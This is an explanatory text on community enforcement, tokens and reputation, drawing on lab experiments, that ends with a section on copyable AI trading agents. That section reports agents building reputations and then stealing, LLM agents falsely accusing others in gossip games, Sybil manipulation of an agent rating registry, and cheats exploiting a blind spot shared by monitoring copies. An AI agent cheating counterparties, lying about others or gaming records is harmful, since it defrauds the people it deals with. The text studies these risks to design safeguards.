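Wolitzky proves the much more general result that people in any connected network can use talk and tokens to achieve every payoff that would be possible if everyone saw everything. Talk alone guarantees this only in networks where no single person can keep information from reaching others. The result assumes that both people in a relationship see the same evidence of what happened between them, and that each pair has a stable way to punish each other as harshly as possible, such as mutual defection. In the general proof, people use tokens in a less familiar way, passing them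 back and forth in amounts that encode what happened.

The tokens must also be infinitely divisible. Otherwise, Carol's holdings eventually reach a maximum. After that, Bob never has to bring her more tokens than she has given back to him since, so he can cheat Ann and pay Carol with the tokens she gave him. With divisible tokens, the payments can shrink each round, so Ann never runs out and Bob can't build up a reserve without someone noticing.

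Finally, everyone has to know how many tokens each person started with. If Bob might have a private supply, the token he gives Carol is no longer evidence that he treated Ann well.

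## Laboratory experiments with randomly matched strangers

Permanent defection is an equilibrium even when cooperation is too, so we can't predict from theory what people will do. To find out, economists have paid volunteers, mostly students, to play the prisoner's dilemma on computers with partners they can't identify.

Duffy and Ochs used the laboratory game described at the start, with g = ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.9. In their main sessions, 14 students played about ten games in a row. The students kept the same partner for a whole game in some sessions and got a random partner each round in others. Cooperation was an equilibrium in both cases. Among 14 strangers, contagion deters cheating if δ is at least about 0.82, and they checked that victims would also be willing to punish.

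In the first round, 48% of the students in fixed pairs and 43% of the strangers cooperated, which is not a significant difference. As the session went on, cooperation in fixed pairs rose from 46% in the first half to 63% in the second, while among strangers it fell from about 10% to less than 5%. Strangers in smaller groups of six, for whom the threshold is only about 0.74, did not cooperate more.

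Some groups switched between fixed pairs and random matching halfway through the experiment. Students who had learned to cooperate in fixed pairs stopped almost immediately when their partners began to change, and those who had learned to defect against strangers soon cooperated once they were in fixed pairs.

Camera and Casari reached a much more hopeful conclusion. In their experiment, strangers played in groups of four, with g and ℓ both 1/3 and a continuation probability of 0.95. They cooperated 59.5% of the time, and the rate rose from 55% in the first two games to 66.5% in the last two.

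### Why the two experiments disagree

Camera and Casari's students had less to gain by cheating, could expect longer games and belonged to smaller groups. To measure the effect of group size, Camera and Casari ran extra sessions with 14 people without changing anything else about the game. The table compares the results. The fourth column gives the lowest δ at which contagion, or the partner's retaliation in fixed pairs, deters cheating.

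| | δ | g and ℓ | δ needed | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed pairs** | 0.90 | 1 | 0.50 | 54.9% |
| **14 strangers** | 0.90 | 1 | 0.82 | 7.5% |
| **4 strangers** | 0.95 | 1/3 | 0.44 | 59.5% |
| **14 strangers** | 0.95 | 1/3 | 0.65 | 23.6% |

Group size seems to explain much of the disagreement, since cooperation fell by 36 percentage points when the group grew from four to 14. The comparison isn't perfect, because the larger groups played only one game and couldn't learn from earlier ones. Duffy and Ochs found no effect of group size, but the temptation to defect was three times as large in their experiment, so their groups of six may already have been too big for cooperation to start.

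These results do not follow the theory closely. With 14 people and g = ℓ = 1/3, simple contagion isn't a sequential equilibrium at δ = 0.95. The first victim loses 1/3 by cooperating for one more round instead of defecting, but can expect to gain about 0.44 later because more players keep cooperating. Players could solve this problem with Ellison's resets, since they all saw the random number that decided whether the game went on. But in Duffy and Ochs's game, contagion is an equilibrium without any such device, and people cooperated much less. This suggests that a smaller temptation to defect helped more than a credible threat of contagion.

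### Do people spread defection?

Camera and Casari estimated how students in the groups of four responded when a partner defected. Over the next five rounds, a typical student was 43 to 52 percentage points less likely to cooperate with anyone, and after that about 55 points less likely, with no sign of a return to cooperation. On average, then, students behaved much as the contagion strategy prescribes.

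*Cooperative Strategies in Groups of Strangers*, an analysis of four-person groups, finds that the contagion strategy describes aggregate play well but individual play badly. In *Strategies of cooperation and punishment among students and clerical workers*, Bigoni, Camera and Casari estimated which of twelve strategies people used, allowing for occasional mistakes. They used the data from Camera and Casari's students and repeated the experiment with clerical staff from the same university.

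| Strategy | Students | Clerical workers |
|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 18% | 16% |
| **Always defect** | 24% | 37% |
| **Punish for a while, then cooperate again** | 30% | 20% |
| **Punish everyone permanently** | 29% | 27% |

Most people in the last row tolerated two or three defections before they gave up on the group. Only 6% of students and 10% of workers followed the contagion strategy exactly. Bigoni and colleagues also report that in their earlier work, about one person in four behaved consistently with it. That figure is higher partly because different strategies often lead to the same actions. For example, someone who never meets a defector can appear to follow the contagion strategy without ever punishing anyone.

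With this mixture of strategies, a cheat would face less punishment than in the theory, because some victims forgive and others never retaliate. Cooperation would also be hard to start. If 24% of students always defect and are spread at random, about a third of four-person groups but only about 2% of 14-person groups would contain none of them. In Camera and Casari's experiment, all four players cooperated in the first round in 36% of groups.

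Workers cooperated about 16 percentage points less than students. Results from students may therefore not generalise to other groups, although the workers were university clerks, who don't represent society as a whole either. Most earlier experiments had found students less cooperative, but those experiments typically had a known last round.

Players' preferences may matter as much as how the game is set up. *Social preferences under the shadow of the future*, a series of preregistered experiments from 2024, grouped people by how much they cared about others' payoffs. Prosocial people sustained high cooperation in indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas when they played only with each other. The standard theory of community enforcement assumes that everyone is selfish.

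Duffy and Ochs also looked for willing cooperators by asking each student, before some sessions, how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate in a single round for the student to do so. Between half and four-fifths of the students in each session named a number, typically around eight, and nearly all the rest said they would never cooperate. In the repeated games that followed, those who had named a number usually cooperated three to five times as often as the others, but even they rarely cooperated because they expected few others to. Many strangers thus seem willing to cooperate if they are confident that enough others will.

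### Playing against robots that follow the rule

Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, removed uncertainty about how other people would play. Each student joined a population of 12 in which the other 11 players were robots, and knew that the robots followed the contagion strategy.

Duffy and Xie's experiment tested the counterintuitive prediction that, in a population of fixed size, cooperation is easier to sustain when people meet in larger groups. The 12 players split into random pairs every round in one treatment and into two groups of six in the other. A player in a group of six earned more when more of the other five cooperated, but could always earn an extra 0.5 by defecting. Duffy and Xie set the payoffs so that everyone earned 1 under full cooperation and 0.5 under full defection, regardless of group size.

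When players meet in pairs, only one other player sees a defection. Even if the number of defectors doubles every round, it takes four rounds for all 12 players to start defecting. In a group of six, five others see the first defection. When the population is reshuffled, each of the two new groups almost certainly includes some of those six players, so everyone is defecting after two rounds. Contagion therefore deters cheating if δ is at least about 0.81 in pairs, or about 0.63 in groups of six. The experiment used 0.75, so cheating was profitable in pairs but not in groups of six.

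Students cooperated 36% of the time in pairs and 80% in groups of six. In groups of six, cooperation rose from 73% in the first half of the session to 87% in the second, as students learned how quickly their own defections led others to defect against them, while in pairs it stayed at about 36%. These percentages are imprecise because one treatment had only 12 students and the other ten, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

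People can therefore understand contagion and respond to it when they are sure that others will carry it out. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether a larger group of real people would cooperate, because each extra person might not follow the rule. Duffy and Xie used robots because they expected uncertainty about others' behavior to be worse in larger groups.

### Punishing one person

When people can punish a cheat directly, they often prefer this to defecting against everyone. In another treatment with groups of four, Camera and Casari let players pay 5 points to take 10 points from the partner they had just met. Mutual cooperation earned each player 25 points. A selfish player would never pay to do this, because the fine doesn't affect how anyone outside the match behaves and partners remain anonymous. Yet cooperators who met a defector paid to fine them 58% of the time, and cooperation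 rose from 59.5% to 74.2%.

Fines seem to have worked mainly by keeping victims cooperative. Cheated players who imposed a fine cooperated in the next round 76% of the time, compared with 47% for those who didn't. The two groups may already have differed, since people who care more about cooperation may also be keener to punish. The effect on cheaters was weaker. Among players who had exploited a cooperator, 35% of those who were fined cooperated in the next round, compared with 24% of those who weren't.

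The fines also used up part of what the extra cooperation produced. Groups achieved 60% of the possible gain over permanent defection without fines and 65% with them, a much smaller improvement than the improvement in cooperation.

Bigoni and colleagues estimate that the share of students who always defected fell from 24% to 8% when fines were available. Most of the students who always defected without fines were therefore not committed defectors in the theoretical sense, because their behaviour changed with the rules. Among workers, the share fell less, from 37% to 25%, and workers were also less willing to fine anyone.

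### Records with and without names

Camera and Casari also tested whether people use information about the rest of the group. In one treatment, everyone saw all four players' actions, but not who had taken them. In theory, this makes cooperation easier to sustain, but the cooperation rate stayed at about 59%. Players responded strongly when their own partner defected and much less when they saw a defection in the other match.

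When the same information came with each player's identity, cooperation rose to 81.5%, the highest rate in the experiment. But players made little use of the part of the public record that concerned other people. They mostly defected against those who had cheated them personally and kept cooperating with those who had cheated someone else.

The players were therefore relying on personal enforcement, which is enough in a group of four. With g = 1/3 and δ = 0.95, retaliation by the victim alone deters cheating in groups of up to 58 people. In a larger population, a record would help only if people were willing to punish on behalf of others, and these players showed little willingness to do so.

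Duffy and Ochs gave their 14 strangers much less information, and it raised cooperation much less. Some players saw what their partner had done in the previous round, which is a first-order record. Others saw the average payoff from their partner's last match, which also reflects what the other player in that match did. Cooperation averaged below 20% in both treatments. Only the players who saw the average payoff cooperated significantly more than players with no information, but cooperation did not differ significantly between the two information treatments.

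The theory of records helps explain why neither worked well. In this game g equals ℓ, the borderline case in which first-order records give players no strict reason to punish. The average payoff avoids this problem because it shows whether exactly one of the two players defected, and players could use it as a Bad label that lasts one round. But at δ = 0.9, a cheat who misses one round of cooperation loses only 0.9, slightly less than the gain of 1 from cheating, so the label would have had to last longer to deter cheating.

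Other experiments have found larger effects, at least at first. Duffy and Ochs describe a study by Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005) in which people could give up a small payoff to give a stranger a large one. When giving was expensive, people gave much more if their next partner would learn something about how they had behaved. The game had a known last round, so purely selfish players would never have given anything. Schwartz, Young and Zvinakis (2000) studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which showing people part of their partner's past had a large effect on initial cooperation, but cooperation declined with experience. Duffy and Xie cite an experiment by Duffy, Xie and Lee (2013) in which information about past play significantly increased trust and reciprocity between randomly matched strangers in a trust game.

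Cooperation may not improve at all when people are left to build the record themselves. In one laboratory study, strangers who could request or provide information about past conduct did so often, yet they cooperated less than groups without that option. People can learn from a record who has defected, but they still have to agree on how to respond. Records also work less well if people can escape them, as in Wibral's laboratory market.

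### Gifts and tokens

Tokens give people a simpler rule to agree on, because a helper only has to check whether the other person can pay. Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2013) tested this in *Money and trust among strangers*, where people played a helping game like the one in the last section, with or without tokens.

Without tokens, people cooperated less in larger groups, even though full cooperation was an equilibrium at every group size. The payoff from cooperating and what people could observe were the same at every size, so they can't explain the decline. With tokens, people came to expect payment for their help, and cooperation stayed stable as groups grew.

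Payment replaced a norm of helping for free. This matters little if the norm is about to collapse anyway, but in a small group that already cooperates well, tokens add less and can leave a person who has none without help. Tokens are therefore most useful in large groups. Camera and colleagues explain the difference with an evolutionary model in which people follow different strategies. In this model, cooperation survives with tokens but collapses without them, because free riders then do better than people who help everyone.

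In *Partners or Strangers?*, a later experiment by Bigoni, Camera and Casari, people could choose to interact with a fixed partner or in a larger group of strangers, where they could earn more. Without money, most people were reluctant to join the larger group. Those who joined cooperated so little that they got a smaller share of the possible gains than people in partnerships. The larger groups succeeded only when their members began, on their own initiative, to use tokens as a stable form of money.

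Duffy and Puzzello (2014) compared gifts with money in the Lagos and Wright model from the last section, in which patient people can in theory do without money. Participants used money when they had it, and they were worse off in the treatments without it. This result and those of Camera and colleagues suggest that people use tokens to coordinate, even where a norm of giving would in principle make tokens unnecessary.

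### How far small groups can test the theory

The experiments on the prisoner's dilemma used far smaller populations than the theory mainly covers. Duffy and Ochs's laboratory had only 30 computers, so they could not have tested larger groups. The difference between a threshold that grows with N and one that grows with log N is barely visible at that size.

Long horizons are just as difficult to create in the laboratory. Camera and Casari's games lasted 20 rounds on average, and a session of about 110 rounds took two and a half hours. At that pace, ten players using the plan behind the full folk theorem would need about 450 hours just for the reports in a single block. Random stopping can make players care about future rounds they may never play, but they still have to believe that a game with a very high continuation probability could last that long.

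Experimenters also can't deliberately recruit people who will defect whatever the incentives, and they don't know how many they have recruited by accident. It is therefore hard to tell whether such committed defectors caused cooperation to collapse in Duffy and Ochs's groups. Suppose a third of their students were committed defectors. Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound would still allow the others an average payoff of a little under half of what they would get from full cooperation. Since g = ℓ, the average payoff across the whole group equals the share of cooperation, which was only 0.075. The bound therefore can't explain so little cooperation, and pessimism about what others would do is a more likely explanation.

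Robots could make a direct test possible. Duffy and Xie suggest gradually replacing robots that follow the contagion strategy with people, to find out how many reliable players a population needs before everyone else learns to cooperate. Experimenters could also program robots to defect in every round, with each player having a known chance of being one. If that chance were 10% and g and ℓ were both 1, the population would still need more than 110 players for the bound to rule out average payoffs above a quarter of the cooperative level.

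## Whether community enforcement can discipline copyable AI agents

Companies and individuals now let software trade for them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an AI agent as a system in which a language model repeatedly plans a step towards a goal, acts through its tools and observes the result. Some agents already deal with strangers on the open internet. According to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), one payment system for agents handled over 160 million payments in the year before June 2026.

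Someone buying an agent's services has the same problem as the eBay buyers described at the start. But the theory assumes N separate players, each with their own stake in future dealings. One operator can run thousands of agents, easily give each a new name, and shut any of them down after a single transaction.

### Who has a future to lose

In the models so far, the same person chooses whether to cheat, keeps the gain and suffers the punishment. With an AI agent, different parties can fill these roles.

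A running copy of a model, or instance, may last for only one task. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, point out that operators can clone and retire agents at machine speed. Threatening such a copy with exclusion next week is useless because it will no longer be running. The underlying model lasts longer, but it collects no income, and a new version will replace it. Its developer has future sales to lose, but if thousands of operators use the model, one dishonest agent will hardly affect those sales.

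The operator keeps the money and normally expects to stay in business, so the discount factor δ that matters is usually the operator's. Punishing the operator can work even if they never intended to cheat, because it gives them a reason to supervise the agent or switch to a better model. But other traders have to know which agents belong to that operator.

An operator resembles the lasting organisations in overlapping-generations models, with software versions in place of staff. If each version inherits the previous version's record, the operator has a reason to keep the old version honest until it is replaced. But customers of the new version then rely on a record that came from different software.

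### What happened in an open registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Anyone can register an agent, and almost anyone can rate it. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all registrations and ratings on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

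| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Registered agents** | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| **Valid file listing at least one service** | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| **Reviewers** | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| **Reviewers flagged as coordinated** | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| **Median cost of posting a rating** | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| **Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones** | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

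Most of the 173,473 registrations were not working businesses. More than half of the Ethereum registrations never pointed to a description file, and 49,187 agents, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain, used the same template description of a trading agent.

The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can get round this by sending a little money to a new account and posting the rating from there. Multiple accounts secretly run by one party are called Sybil identities. To find them, Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer's account and flagged reviewers who shared a source. This method could also flag strangers who got their first funds from the same service, so the percentages are estimates. Some of the behaviour is hard to explain innocently, though. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them were never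 used again.

At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task to show that a dealing had taken place. The few proofs that reviewers supplied were unchecked claims, and on Base the share of ratings that were flagged was the same with or without a proof.

Manipulating an average is also cheap. If an agent has four ratings that average 80, four more ratings of 100 raise the average to 90 and cost about one cent on Base. If users average the raw numbers, a single rating can be enough, because the registry accepts almost any value. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. The standard warns against unfiltered averages and leaves better scores to others, but those scores must still start from these ratings.

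A record of this kind can't support the punishments described earlier, since operators can in effect write their own records and those of their rivals. Requiring dues from newcomers is also less effective, because an operator with a thousand names can have its agents deal with each other until they all look like established traders. Each registered identity is also a transferable token, so an operator leaving the market can sell a good name to someone who plans to abuse it.

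However, little money depended on these ratings. Among agents on Base whose income Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents in total. The study therefore shows how easily people can corrupt an open record, but not how operators would behave if they had a large business to protect.

### When a good reputation makes cheating pay

Even an accurate record may not prevent cheating if an operator can exploit the trust it brings. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gain from cheating is the same for everyone, but a trusted agent usually handles more money than an unknown one and so can steal more. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli base a model on this difference in *Tempting the Agent* (2026).

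Customers decide how much business, v, to entrust to an agent each round based on its score and the length of its track record. An honest agent earns a share f of v as its fee, while a cheating agent takes a larger share, θ, but then pays a fixed cost to set up again and restarts with very little business.

In the simplest case, reputations change so slowly that v is practically constant until the agent cheats. Honest business is then worth fv/(1 − δ) in total, and theft yields θv immediately. A better reputation raises both amounts, but it raises the gain from theft faster if

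θ > f/(1 − δ).

Gatta and colleagues use θ = 0.7 and f = 0.06 in most of their numerical work. With these values and δ = 0.9, each unit of business is worth 0.6 to an honest agent and 0.7 to a thief. If restarting costs 0.05 and leaves the agent with 1% of the maximum business of 1 unit, cheating is more profitable than honesty only for agents with more than about 0.45 units. An agent could serve its customers honestly until its business grew past that size, then rob them. At δ = 0.95, each unit is worth 1.2 to an honest agent, and agents of every size stay honest.

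With free restarts, every agent now cheats at δ = 0.9. At δ = 0.95, agents smaller than about 0.27 now cheat because they give up little by starting again, while larger ones remain honest. More frequent customers raise δ, which favours honesty unless the operator plans to abandon the name soon anyway.

Gatta and colleagues find that forcing a cheat to start over generally deters more cheating than letting it keep its name and damaged record. The damage can be small. If each new rating makes up 1% of a running average, one theft lowers a perfect score only to 99%.

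A deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats directly reduces the gain from theft. Suppose tying up money costs 3% of the deposit per round. At δ = 0.9, with the restart cost of 0.05, a deposit of about 8% of the business entrusted to the agent is enough to keep even the largest agent honest. This deposit costs honest agents about 4% of their fees.

Deposits have two less obvious drawbacks. First, they give an honest agent less reason to provide good service, because the extra business from a better reputation requires a larger deposit. Second, if tying up money costs more than 1 − δ per round, a larger deposit can bring a busy agent closer to cheating, because it reduces the value of honest business by more than it reduces the gain from theft. In the simple case above, this never makes an honest agent cheat as long as holding the deposit costs less than the fee.

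The model also assumes that someone can recognise cheating and seize the deposit. If a customer complains that a report was worthless, somebody has to decide who is right, as the judge does in the Law Merchant model.

### Gossip among language-model agents

Students in laboratory experiments made little use of information about people who had cheated someone else. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested whether language models do better. Their main game is the biologists' donation game, in which a donor decides whether to help a recipient. Each player then takes the other role with a new partner, and no pair meets twice. They instruct each agent to maximise its own long-term payoff, and set δ to 0.99.

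With gossip, the recipient sends everyone a message about how the donor behaved, in one of five tones ranging from praise to criticism. Later donors can read all past messages before deciding whether to help. The table shows how often agents helped in the version with no fixed end, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o mini** | 36% | 99% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode** | 0% | 94% |
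| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 0% | 94% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 8% | 60% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode** | 0% | 100% |
| **o4-mini** | 0% | 98% |
| **Kimi K2** | 0% | 73% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 0% | 69% |

The averages for Gemini and Qwen have standard errors of more than 20 percentage points, which suggests that some groups cooperated almost completely and others hardly at all. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

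The models designed for step-by-step reasoning responded to incentives much as the theory predicts. They never helped without gossip, and when they knew how many rounds the game would last, they mostly refused to help even with gossip. Some chat models helped in both cases, although helping wasn't in their interest. A buyer might prefer to deal with one of these chat models, but so would someone planning to cheat it.

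Gossip also gave the agents some protection against bad actors. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused to help, the others helped it less and less. In another test, two agents always refused to help, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two liars, partly because the ordinary agents compared the messages with their own experience.

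Replacing the messages with a 0 or 1 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents knew in advance which number was good. Even then, several models did worse than with full messages. Language therefore helped the agents agree on what a record means, which the theory usually assumes they already do.

But these groups were far more orderly than an open market. Every agent kept one name, and each message reached everyone at once, so the gossip worked more like a public record than like news passed from person to person. The groups also faced only two liars, a much weaker threat than an operator who can create a thousand.

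*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) studies how an agent could learn a community's rules without being told them. This is hard because helping a stranger benefits the agent only indirectly, through what the stranger reports and how later partners respond. Standard trial-and-error methods treat this delayed effect as noise, and the resulting agents act the same way whatever a partner's reputation.

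The new method uses public behaviour to estimate how others respond, then uses calculus to trace the effect of each action through those responses. Suppose each unit of help loses the giver 1 and gains the recipient 3. If an extra unit raises the giver's reputation by 0.5, and each unit of reputation brings 0.8 more units of help from a later partner, the giver gets back 3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.2. This is more than the 1 given up, so helping is worthwhile.

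The learning agent earned 99% of what full cooperation would have given it, against partners that followed fixed rules from the biologists' "leading eight". It learned both whom to help and what to report about others. So an agent can learn to behave well when a community's rules reward it. If the rules reward flattery or false accusations instead, an agent could learn those the same way. An experiment with one learner also doesn't show whether a population of learners would arrive at good rules.

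### What copying makes easier

Copies of an agent can share a memory, which spreads news of cheating faster than gossip does among people. Suppose that 1,000 operators each run 1,000 agents, and that all million agents meet at random. If an agent remembers only its own dealings, it will meet the agent that cheated it about once in a million rounds. With g = 0.2, personal retaliation then deters cheating only if δ is at least 0.999995. If an operator's agents share a blacklist, the cheater meets one of them about once in a thousand rounds, and the threshold falls to 0.995.

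The threshold falls much further, to 1/6, if traders can also see which operator each agent belongs to. In an average round, one operator's 1,000 agents have about one meeting with another operator's 1,000 agents. If an agent cheats in that meeting, the victim's operator can refuse to cooperate with the cheat's entire fleet from the next round on. Two large operators who recognise each other are therefore in the same position as a fixed pair, and they hardly need the rest of the community to punish cheating.

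Exact logs would also help, because community enforcement works less well when honest dealings appear to fail. Some of these apparent failures are only lost messages or disputed payments, and signed logs could remove those. Logs help less when the parties dispute the quality of the work. Reid and colleagues note that software errors show up quickly, whereas checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner.

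### When copies fail together

Copies of an AI model share the same weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and therefore the same flaws. Shared flaws matter for Sugaya and Wolitzky's anti-folk theorem, in which a rational player can pass for one more player who always defects because nobody can predict how many such players there are.

Suppose that 1,000 anonymous agents all run one model, which has a 1% chance of being a committed defector, meaning that it always defects. Either all of the agents are then committed defectors or none are, so very patient agents using contagion could cooperate with a probability of 99%. If each agent instead had an independent 1% chance of being a committed defector, a group of this size would almost never be free of them.

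This advantage disappears if agents can also fail separately. Operators write their own instructions and connect their own tools, and some will get this wrong. If each agent has an independent 1% chance of a fault that makes it always defect, the number of such agents is unpredictable even when the shared model is sound. A cheat can hide among them as easily as before, because adding a shared risk never makes their number easier to predict. Shared flaws therefore weaken the theorem only where independent faults are very rare.

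If each operator's agents all behave alike, the number of independent operators matters more than the number of agents. If 1,000 operators run a million agents between them and 1% of the operators always defect, one more dishonest operator shifts the distribution of the number of defecting operators by a total variation distance of about 0.13. If the million agents were independent, one more defecting agent would shift the distribution of the number of defecting agents by only 0.004. By this measure, a market dominated by a few large operators is easier to discipline.

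When agents can see which model a partner runs, shared weights also help them learn about partners faster. A trader who would need a million observations to learn about a million unrelated strangers may need only a few dozen to learn about the models those strangers run. But traders have to learn again whether to trust each new version. If each yearly version has a 1% chance of a disastrous flaw, the chance that at least one version in ten years has such a flaw is nearly 10%.

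The traders who are supposed to detect and punish cheating may be copies too. If ten independent traders each miss a certain trick half the time, all ten will miss it about once in a thousand times. If they are copies with the same blind spot, all ten may miss it half the time. A cheat who finds such a trick can use it against everyone, and no third party will notice anything to punish.

Correlation makes individual cheats easier to deter but can make the whole market fail at once. Neither the registry study nor the gossip experiments measured how often the whole market fails. The uneven results for Gemini and Qwen could reflect such failures, but they could also arise because cooperation and defection both tend to spread within a group.

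### Making someone answerable

The most direct remedy is to tie each agent to a person or company that will outlast it. Ramil and colleagues propose an identity that combines a fingerprint of the model, a record of its typical behaviour, a cryptographic key, and a signed link to a responsible human. The behavioural check is meant to catch an operator who earns a good reputation with one model and then secretly substitutes another.

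Only the link to a human addresses the incentive to cheat, and an operator could get around it by paying other people to register agents in their own names. A fingerprint can show that two agents run the same model, but they may still behave differently because their instructions and tools differ. The fingerprint also changes with every update, so the community has to decide whether a new version keeps the old record.

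Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, also bind the agent's code to a responsible user. They keep separate reputations for different kinds of work, so an agent can't earn a good reputation on cheap translation jobs and then use it to steal from investors. But each reputation is then based on fewer dealings, which makes it less informative. Their evidence comes from a prototype and simulations, so it doesn't show how well the idea would work in a real market.

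Common standards for such links are at an early stage. In their survey *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards specifically for AI agents were final. Reid and colleagues also point out that no central authority governs agents in open environments, so a company that deploys an agent can't impose such controls on other agents by itself.

Deposits can be used without knowing who is behind an agent. An operator with a thousand names needs a thousand deposits, and abandoning a name after cheating doesn't bring the money back. Deposits suit dealings where software can verify a breach, such as failing to deliver a file on time. For other services, they depend on a trustworthy judge, and they favour operators who can afford to tie up money.

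Xiong and colleagues recommend several ways to limit how much Sybil identities can sway ratings, including using medians instead of averages, capping the influence of each funding source, and requiring evidence of a genuine transaction. Proof of payment isn't enough by itself, since an operator can pay its own agent and keep the money.

Zhang and colleagues propose AgentValve, a system that limits losses instead of trying to identify fake accounts. Each agent sets how much it trusts certain others, and a payment can go ahead only if chains of trust from buyer to seller have enough unused capacity. Friendships in the Peruvian lending study had limited capacity in the same way. If honest agents extend trust of 10 to each of two dishonest ones, at most 20 is at risk at any time, even if the dishonest agents create 10,000 more identities and declare unlimited trust in each other. In tests with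 up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit.

A dishonest buyer could instead try to use up the trust between honest agents by making payments and then complaining about them. But to gain access to that trust, the buyer first has to pay honest sellers and rate them well. If chains have at most four links, each dollar paid this way can destroy at most three dollars of trust between honest agents.

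AgentValve charges about $0.04 to $0.21 to approve a common payment, which is a lot in a market where the typical paid agent has earned less than a dollar. It also needs a set of honest accounts from which trust can spread, and newcomers have to pay one of them to get their first link as a seller. Someone has to choose those accounts, and buyers have to trust that choice before the system can protect them.
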